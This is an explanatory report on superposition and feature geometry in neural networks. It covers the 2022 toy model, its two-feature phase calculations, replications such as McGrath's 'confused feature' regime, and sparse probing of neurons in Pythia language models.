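# Testing toy-model predictions of superposition and feature geometry in large language models

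## Features, neurons and superposition

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute what they do, superposition means that a layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, brought the idea to wide attention. The team trained very small networks on artificial data and found that these networks stored extra properties in overlapping, often symmetrical arrangements, provided that each property appeared rarely. They suspected that large language models do something similar, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

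### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. At the end, the unembedding matrix, which also has one row per token, turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for each possible next token. The rows of both matrices are the token vectors. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and most reasoning about superposition is about such arrows.

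The residual stream runs between the two tables. For each position in the text, the model keeps one vector. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that layers use to pass information to one another, and that does no processing of its own. The vector may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

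Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate along the stream. An attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at one word can include information about an earlier word. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number. The simplest such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Finally, the layer multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value after the nonlinear function is its activation on that input.

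An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and their outputs must pass through the stream to reach as many neurons above. So there was reason to expect crowding in the stream before anyone had trained a toy model to study it.

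### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being plural. This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues (2022) considered three versions of it. The first counts any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a protein-folding model might discover about chemistry before people do. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular.

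A representation is linear if every feature *i* has a fixed direction *W<sub>i</sub>* in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum *x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub>* + *x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub>* + ..., where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the strength with which feature *i* is present. The feature may be a complicated function of the text; only the step from feature to vector has to be linear. One reads off a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The classic example is from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as though a gender direction ran through the space. One reason to expect linear representations is that a neuron's weights already compute a dot product, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a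 linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas most other formats would take several layers to decode.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because showing that one feature is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Results also depend on the test. GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen" and below 30% on a larger set.

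Whether a model appears to represent something linearly can depend on how the feature is defined. In an experiment on a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained on its activations to tell black discs from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Classifiers trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. The activations did encode the board linearly, but in terms of whose turn it was rather than disc colour, a description that nobody had tried before. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. That seems right, and it makes "language models represent features linearly" a summary of many separate findings.

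### Which axes matter

If a feature can point in any direction, it is not obvious that any single coordinate of an activation vector means anything. For the residual stream, there is an argument that none should. If we rotate everything that a trained transformer's layers write to the stream, and apply the reverse rotation wherever a layer reads from it, the rotations cancel. The altered model gives the same output for every text, but each coordinate of its stream is now a mixture of all the old ones. Because the model's behaviour doesn't favour the old axes over the new, the stream is said to have no privileged basis (set of coordinate axes). *Contravariance Theory* (2026) contains a formal version for an idealised class of networks: any invertible change of coordinates in the stream yields an equivalent network, and after a generic change no coordinate of one network matches any coordinate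 of the other.

Rotating the axes of an MLP layer changes what the layer computes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have the values 1 and −1, a ReLU changes them to 1 and 0. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of about 1.41 and 0. The ReLU leaves these unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 again. The layer's own axes are therefore special, and a network may do better by aligning its features with them. This is why researchers inspect single neurons in MLP layers, though features may still point in other directions.

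The argument about the stream does not hold exactly in real models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, followed up a report by Tim Dettmers that a few stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions, they found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer. Replacing the usual normalisation step with one that ignores the choice of axes did not remove the outliers. Models trained with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers learned as well as ordinary ones, which is evidence against rounding error as the cause. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights during training, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

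Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for values that follow a bell curve and grows with the number of extreme ones. It passed 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the starting point changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size and left gradient descent's solution the same to within rounding error.

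This seems to matter a little for reading a language model. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of 12 models from six families. They paired each unit of one model with the best-matching axis of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes did better in all 12 pairs, but they fell well short of the best rotation the researchers found. A stream coordinate is thus a slightly better place to look for meaning than a random direction, but a much worse one than a well-chosen direction.

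### Three features in two dimensions

Three features, A, B and C, can be represented in a plane by unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. The features are in superposition because there are more of them than dimensions. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. When A is active, it therefore lowers the readings of B and C by half of A's strength. This effect of one active feature on the reading of another is called interference.

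A ReLU after the dot product removes some of it, since it sets negative readings to zero:

| Features active (strength) | Raw readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A (1) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A (1), B (1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A (1), B (0.4) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A (1), B (1), C (1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it can be read exactly. When two are active, both readings are weaker, and the weaker feature may be missed altogether. When all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the point sits at the centre of the page, as it does when no feature is active.

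Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same drawing with red, green and blue as the features. A dark red and a medium salmon fall on the same point, because adding equal amounts of all three colours does not move the point. But if at most two of the three are ever present, each point corresponds to exactly one mixture. So in the third row of the table the point still determines B, though a single dot product followed by a ReLU fails to recover it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes more generally between features that a layer represents linearly and features that the next layer can also read linearly, to a given precision.

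Whether it helps to pack three features into two dimensions depends on how often the features coincide. Suppose each is active independently with probability *p*, called its density. At *p* = 0.05, about 95% of the inputs that contain any of the features contain exactly one, and the network reads that feature without error. A network that gave A and B an axis each would read both without error but lose C entirely. When *p* is close to 1, the features usually coincide, and the interference between them outweighs the benefit of representing a third feature.

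A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. By the Welch–Rankin bound, among *n* unit vectors in *d* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1))) or more. This gives 1/2 for three vectors in the plane, the value in the drawing, and about 0.03 for 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many active features a layer can tolerate if the next step has to identify them through dot products and a ReLU. For suitable arrangements of directions, the number is of order *d*/log *n* when features switch on at random, and of order √*d* when the guarantee has to cover the worst possible combination. These results establish what is possible, and whether training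 finds such an arrangement is an empirical question.

The ideas behind superposition predate the toy models. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986 how a network can spread a concept across many units. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements, which is often possible if most of the numbers are zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as arguably just this idea taken seriously for neural networks, and traces the modern notion to early work on embeddings by Gabriel Goh and by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues. Arora's group found in 2018 that the vector of a word with several senses is roughly a sum of more basic vectors. For "tie", for example, the most important of these lie close to words for clothing and for competition results.

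### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Such neurons are common. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But polysemanticity does not imply superposition, and Lawrence Chan's post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024) gives the standard explanation of why.

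Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two features whose directions are at right angles to each other and 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. The first feature raises the activation of both neurons, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron responds to both features, so a researcher who inspects the neurons one at a time will find both polysemantic. But there are as many dimensions as features, the features don't interfere, and a single rotation of the axes separates them completely, which no rotation can do under superposition.

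Chan lists ways training could produce the harmless kind of polysemanticity. Training may stop at a good but suboptimal solution that mixes unrelated features by accident. Two features that usually occur together may share a neuron. The task may also call for neurons that mix features. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the product *xy* as (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, and its neurons then respond to both *x* and *y* although the problem has only two dimensions. Nonlinear representations could also make neurons look polysemantic. A commenter on the post adds that a neuron might follow a single concept that the researcher lacks, just as entropy would look like an odd mixture of warmth and mingling gases to someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

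Chan has no confirmed case of any of these in a real model and thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the observed polysemanticity. Even so, finding many polysemantic neurons is not enough to establish that a model has more features than dimensions.

### Counting features that nobody has listed

Establishing superposition would mean counting the features, which is easier in toy models than in language models. Elhage and colleagues (2022) generated artificial inputs because they had no "ground truth for features". In their networks each feature is one coordinate of the input, so the experimenters know how many features there are, how often each is active and how much each matters, and they can read every feature's direction straight from the weights. Researchers don't have this information for a language model. They have to choose features by hand and search for their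 directions, use token vectors as stand-ins, or train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to propose candidates. Each method relies on assumptions about what a feature is.

Whether a layer's features are in superposition can depend on the researcher's assumptions about what the features are. Chan gives the example of a library whose books are fantasy, science fiction or historical fiction, and are written in English, Hindi, French or Chinese. The books can be described with two features, genre and language, which are always present. They can also be described with seven features, such as "is fantasy" and "is in Hindi", each of which is usually absent. Models of superposition use the second kind of description. A layer with five dimensions has more than enough for two features but too few to give each of seven its own, so its features would be in superposition only under the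 second description.

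## The 2022 toy model and the predictions drawn from it

The number of features may depend on how a researcher describes the input. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial inputs, each a list of *n* numbers defined in advance as the features. A small network is trained to compress the list into a layer of *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it.

### The network and its data

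Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density *p* is 1 − *S*. In the basic experiments, all features have the same density and switch on independently. The list represents the activations of an imagined, much larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues wanted it to reflect their beliefs that most real features are rare, that features far outnumber neurons, and that some features matter much more than others. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, and a floppy-ear detector greatly helps an image classifier tell dog breeds apart. The uniform distribution was an arbitrary choice, and a footnote lists exponential and power-law distributions as natural alternatives.

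The network has one weight matrix, *W*, and one list of constants, *b*, known as the bias:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*Wx* + *b*)

Here *W*<sup>T</sup> is *W* with its rows and columns exchanged, and column *i* of *W* is *W<sub>i</sub>*, the direction of feature *i*. Written out for a single feature, the output is

*x′<sub>i</sub>* = ReLU( |*W<sub>i</sub>*|² *x<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*W<sub>i</sub>* · *W<sub>j</sub>*) *x<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* )

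The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from every other active feature. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss, a squared error in which each feature counts in proportion to its importance *I<sub>i</sub>*:

*L* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I<sub>i</sub>* (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*)²

The network writes features in with a matrix *W* and reads them out with its transpose, *W*<sup>T</sup>. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives the intuition that if the feature directions had length 1 and were at exact right angles, *W*<sup>T</sup> would undo *W* perfectly, so it should be nearly the best readout when the directions are nearly at right angles. Sharing the matrix also makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias can supply the average value of a feature that the network doesn't store, as a constant output.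 For stored features, a negative bias can push small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

The middle layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis. In this respect it is more like a residual stream or a table of token embeddings than an MLP layer. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues built other versions with a ReLU on the middle layer, including one that computes absolute values.

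The first experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next. When every feature was always active, the network gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five. The less important features shared dimensions first, as pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way. A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, stored the top five features at every sparsity.

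### Feature benefit and interference

The difference between the two networks comes from how each one handles interference. For the linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapted a formula from earlier work by Saxe and others. If we leave out the bias and draw the inputs from a bell curve, the loss is proportional to

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I<sub>i</sub>* (1 − |*W<sub>i</sub>*|²)² + Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *I<sub>j</sub>* (*W<sub>j</sub>* · *W<sub>i</sub>*)²

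The first sum shrinks as the network stores features at closer to full strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this gain feature benefit. The second sum is the penalty for interference, which is zero only if all the stored directions are at right angles.

A linear network gains nothing by storing two equally important features in one dimension. Let *u* and *v* be the squares of their weights. The loss is then (1 − *u*)² + (1 − *v*)² + 2*uv*, which simplifies to 1 + (1 − *u* − *v*)². Its minimum is 1, which occurs whenever *u* + *v* = 1. The network can reach this minimum by giving the whole dimension to one feature or by splitting it between the two. Storing both at full strength in opposite directions gives a loss of 2. When importances differ, the best solution at any level of sparsity keeps the *m* most important features, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions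 along which data vary most.

For the ReLU network, Elhage and colleagues sorted the inputs by how many features are active:

*L* = *p<sup>n</sup>* *L<sub>n</sub>* + ... + *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> *L*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> *L*<sub>0</sub>

*L<sub>k</sub>* is the loss on inputs with *k* active features. When *p* is very small, the last two terms dominate. *L*<sub>0</sub> only penalises positive biases, which would make the network report features on an empty input. For inputs with one feature active at full strength, *L*<sub>1</sub> becomes

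Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I<sub>i</sub>* (1 − ReLU(|*W<sub>i</sub>*|² + *b<sub>i</sub>*))² + Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *I<sub>j</sub>* ReLU(*W<sub>j</sub>* · *W<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*)²

This formula has the same two parts as the linear one, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. As with the three features in a plane, negative interference therefore adds no error when only one feature is active, so two features with opposite directions can share a dimension without error on such inputs.

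*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses an example to quantify how much a ReLU helps recover features in superposition. Two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in opposite directions along one dimension. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains a share of 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the feature density, or about 99% at a density of 0.01. A linear probe is a linear readout, so it could score poorly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

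Positive interference is harder to remove. When five features share a plane evenly, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31. A feature active at strength 1 therefore raises the readings of its two neighbours by 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would cancel this, but it would also lower the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. Lengthening the directions can restore the reading at one strength but not at all strengths, because the bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong activations. In the trained networks, the compromise was a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

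The argument from single active features is weaker when there are many features. With 400 features at a density of 0.01, four are active on average, and only about 9% of inputs have one or none. Elhage and colleagues did not write out the terms for denser inputs, but they pointed out that their trained networks tend to arrange features in small groups at right angles to one another. Only a few others then interfere with each feature, so collisions are less frequent than the total number of active features suggests.

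### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case in which superposition can occur has two features and is simple enough to work out in full by hand. The calculation below is original to this report but uses the data and loss of Elhage and colleagues. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance *I*, which is at most 1, and both have density *p*.

One option is to store only the first feature, with *W* = [1, 0]. The network then reproduces this feature exactly but can only output a constant for the second. The best constant is the second feature's mean, *p*/2, which the bias supplies. The remaining error is that feature's variance. The square of an active feature averages 1/3, so the variance is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, and the loss is *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4).

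The other option is to store the two features as opposites, with *W* = [1, −1] and zero bias. The hidden value is *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). Both outputs are exact unless both features are active, which happens with probability *p*². In that case, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.4 give outputs of 0.5 and 0, each 0.4 too low. The smaller of two uniform random numbers has an average square of 1/6, so the loss is (1 + *I*)*p*²/6.

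The opposite pair has the lower loss when (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 < *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). Dividing by *p* and multiplying by 12 gives 2(1 + *I*)*p* < 4*I* − 3*Ip*, and therefore

*p* < 4*I* / (5*I* + 2)

| Density *p* | Drop the second, *I* = 1 | Opposite pair, *I* = 1 | Drop the second, *I* = 0.1 | Opposite pair, *I* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.0083 | 0.1833 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.0104 | 0.0458 |
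| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |

At equal importance the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the features need not be rare. At *I* = 0.1 it falls to 0.16, because storing the pair adds *p*²/6 to the loss on the first feature, however unimportant the second is. The loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to *p*, while the loss from storing a pair shrinks in proportion to *p*², because an error occurs only when both features are active. At a density of 0.01 and equal importance, dropping a feature causes about a hundred times as much loss as storing the pair.

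The threshold depends on the setup. Letting the pair's weights grow slightly above 1 reduces its loss by about 3% at the boundary and moves the threshold at equal importance from 0.57 to about 0.58. In the on-or-off example of Shi and colleagues, the opposite pair has lower loss below a density of 1/2. That threshold assumes that the alternative outputs zero for the feature it drops. If it outputs the feature's mean instead, the threshold becomes 1/3. In all these variants, superposition has lower loss once features are rare enough.

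Feature densities in language models could be very small. Elhage and colleagues remarked that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. For two features that rare, with nothing else competing for the dimension, the inequality would favour the pair once the less important feature had half a millionth of the other's importance.

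### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by training networks over a grid, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They recorded whether the second feature was missing, in superposition, or the only feature represented in the dimension. Next to this map they drew a theoretical one showing which of the weights [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] has the lowest loss at each point.

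The two maps have the same three regions. At high density, the more important feature takes the dimension, so the second feature is not represented when its importance is below 1 and has the dimension to itself when its importance is above 1. Superposition occurs at low density and extends to the highest density when the two features are equally important. In the calculation above, superposition occurs for *I* > 1 when *p* < 4/(5 + 2*I*), and all three regions meet at *I* = 1 and *p* = 4/7.

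The borders are sharp because the loss curves of two quite different weight settings cross there. At equal importance, as the density *p* increases past 4/7, the slope of the minimum loss with respect to density drops from 0.38 to 0.05, and the best second weight jumps from −1 to 0. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, explaining in a footnote that they meant any discontinuous change, whereas physicists usually reserve the term for infinitely large systems.

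"Toy Models of Superposition" includes a second diagram, for three features in two dimensions, which compares four arrangements: dropping the third feature, dropping one of the others, pairing the third with one of the others as opposites, and pairing the first two as opposites so that the third has a dimension to itself. The borders between arrangements are again sharp. The comparison omits the triangle, in which all three features share the plane equally, although it is the best arrangement when the features are equally important and equally sparse.

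Both kinds of diagram are limited as evidence about what is optimal. The theoretical ones compare only a few hand-picked candidates. The empirical ones show where training ended, as Shi and colleagues point out, and that may not be the optimum. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a new sweep with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 features. With 20 features, each could have had its own dimension, yet the first run classed 8% of features as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95 and 82% at 0.99, because the networks had not trained for long enough. Very sparse features rarely produce a training signal, so unfinished training is most likely to resemble superposition where theory most strongly predicts it.

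The toy model's behavior also depends on its scale. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), Guo, Liu and Gore trained it on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the width of the layer. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with directions of nearly equal length and one with almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. The share of features in the first group rose smoothly with width until it reached 100% at a critical width. This width grew in proportion to *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the number of features and *E* is the average number active at a time. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had used compressed sensing to derive a limit on the model with the same form. Below the critical width, the layer still stored more features than it had dimensions. A single feature can therefore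 switch abruptly between being stored and not being stored while the number of stored features in a large layer changes gradually, so an experiment that measures only the total probably won't show a jump.

### Replications and McGrath's extra phase

Elhage and colleagues published the paper with comments from several outside researchers with whom they had discussed early results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had reproduced all the plots in the basic experiments and the phase diagrams, and added that the phase diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function". Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced plots similar to the basic results and to two of the geometry and training results, "with very little fuss". Later versions of the web page added more replications, including one by Marius Hobbhahn with identical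 findings. These replications are good reason to trust the toy results, but they all used the same kind of artificial data, so they provide no evidence about whether language models behave the same way.

Redwood's follow-up paper replaced the ReLU with a quadratic function, which allows more of the problem to be solved analytically. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, sharing a dimension can be optimal in this model only for features with higher kurtosis than a normal distribution. Sparse features easily meet this condition, since being almost always zero and occasionally large gives them high kurtosis.

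Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias. Because his solution covers every possible pair of weights, it revealed an arrangement that nobody had thought to compare. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights are both close to 1/√2, so the features point the same way. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime because the network stores something like the sum of the features and cannot distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could happen without correlated features.

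This report's own calculation shows where the extra phase comes from. With both weights at 1/√2, the model blends the features: each output is the average of the two inputs, and at equal importance the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Dropping one feature without a bias gives a loss of *p*/3, which is always higher. Storing the features in opposite directions gives *p*²/3, so blending beats it above *p* = 4/7. Blending helps because the features are never negative, so when the model can't recover them individually, their average is a better guess than zero. A bias can supply a positive guess directly. With a bias, dropping a feature also gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as blending. The extra phase is therefore a real property of the model McGrath solved, but it beats dropping a feature only because that model has no bias.

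His solution also explained two features of the original diagram. The diagram is blurred near the point where the three regions meet because the best weights there can move smoothly from one arrangement towards another. Some settings also have two local minima, and training often misses the better one because its basin of attraction can be much smaller. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues later derived a closed formula for the loss. They found that, with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

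### What Elhage and colleagues expected of real models

The paper's best argument for the model's relevance was that its behaviour was consistent with what researchers had already seen in real networks. It listed four observations:

- Polysemantic neurons exist in a wide range of networks, and they also form in the toy models that have neurons.
- Clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, in real networks as in the toy models.
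- In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Later layers detect more complex things, which are presumably rarer, and the toy model predicts more superposition for rarer features.
- Neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. If that layer's task is to tell apart the uses of one token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, its features would be very rare.

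Only the last of these concerns language models, and it rests on the team's experience, not a reported measurement. The last two also depend on features being rarer in one layer than in another, which nobody had measured. The first two are weak evidence for superposition in particular, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which this happened in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Random starting weights happened to favour several features in the same neuron, and training preserved the overlap. The toy model's ability to reproduce these known facts is a reason to take it seriously, but each fact has at least one other explanation.

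Elhage and colleagues did not expect every result to carry over, and they said which ones they trusted:

| Result in the toy models | What they said about real networks |
|---|---|
| Networks store more features than dimensions | Likely to generalise |
| Some neurons are monosemantic and others polysemantic | Likely to generalise |
| Superposition makes a network easier to fool with small changes to the input | Perhaps likely to generalise |
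| Rarer features lead to more superposition | "A major prediction", supported by InceptionV1 |
| Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each input, should have less superposition | Expected on theoretical grounds, not tested |
| Features arrange themselves as regular polytopes | Much more uncertain; perhaps "too elegant to be true" |
| During training, features jump between arrangements and the loss drops in small steps | Much more uncertain |

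Given this ranking, a language model without superposition would contradict what Elhage and colleagues claimed, but one without polytopes would not, since they thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model. They gave no separate rating for the sharp borders of the phase diagram or for the behaviour of correlated features, which tend towards right angles when there is room and side by side when there is not. Both still shaped their hopes for interpretability. They reasoned that if superposition ends at a sharp border, researchers might be able to push a model across it and remove superposition entirely, with some loss of performance.

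The forecasts were mostly qualitative because nobody knew the density or importance of the features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating both as an open question, and suggested training models of different sizes and working backwards from their losses and neuron activity. They also asked whether superposition would eventually disappear, stay constant or increase as models grew, and whether any statistical test could detect it.

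## Searching individual neurons for features with sparse probes

One way to look for superposition in a language model is to pick a feature that people can label, such as whether a passage is in French, and count the neurons needed to detect it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven models. They wanted to test whether real models, like the toy networks, have dedicated neurons for the most important features and shared neurons for rarer or less important ones.

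A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so it can show that the layer contains this information without showing which neurons carry it. A sparse probe can use only *k* neurons, where the researcher chooses *k*.

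### How a sparse probe works

To probe for French, a researcher runs the model on passages in French and in other languages and records the activation of every neuron in one MLP layer. French is a property of whole passages, so the researcher averages each neuron's activation over each passage. For a property of single words, each example is one token.

The researcher then ranks the neurons by how much their average activation differs between French and other text, and takes the top *k*. This method does nearly as well as more elaborate searches, and trying every possible set of *k* neurons would take far too long. The probe computes a weighted sum of the *k* activations and classifies the text as French if the sum is above a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on some of the examples, tests the probe on the rest, and repeats the procedure for every layer and for different values of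 *k*.

Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds). A perfect probe scores 1. These are their averages over all models and features, using the best layer for each:

| How they chose the neurons | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
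| Search for the best set, with a time limit | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

A sparse probe on one well-chosen neuron achieves most of the performance of a probe on eight. But a probe on eight random neurons also does fairly well, so a good score at a larger *k* (the number of neurons the probe uses) is weak evidence that the model has anything like a dedicated code for the feature.

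If a probe scores high with one neuron (*k* = 1) and barely improves with more, that neuron tracks the feature. If the score is low at *k* = 1 and climbs as *k* grows, the information is spread over several neurons. Superposition would produce this pattern, but so would other arrangements. In an extreme case, probes for false factual statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that these probes were picking up general signs of an unexpected continuation and that the model had no feature for falsehood.

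A neuron may also fire both when the feature is present and on other inputs, which gives high recall and low precision. Such a neuron might be polysemantic, or it might represent something broader than the label. Probing the largest model for passive verbs turned up a neuron that fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. These inputs are related, though they don't form a standard grammatical category.

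Precision also depends on the examples in the test set. Suppose a neuron fires on 99% of occurrences of some phrase and on 0.1% of all other tokens. On a test set of 2,000 positive and 8,000 negative examples, it fires on 1,980 positives and 8 negatives, for a precision above 99%. In ordinary text where the phrase makes up one token in 100,000, about 99% of the neuron's activations are on other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case, a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings.

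### Compound words in early layers

The seven models belong to Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data. They range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The features included human and programming languages, parts of speech, capitalisation, LaTeX markup, a document's source and facts about people, such as their occupation.

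The best evidence for superposition came from 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A model receives each phrase as two tokens, but the phrase means something different from its parts, so it is useful for an early layer to detect the combination. There are so many common phrases like this that a model could hardly give each one its own neuron. For each phrase, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish it from snippets containing only its first word or only its second.

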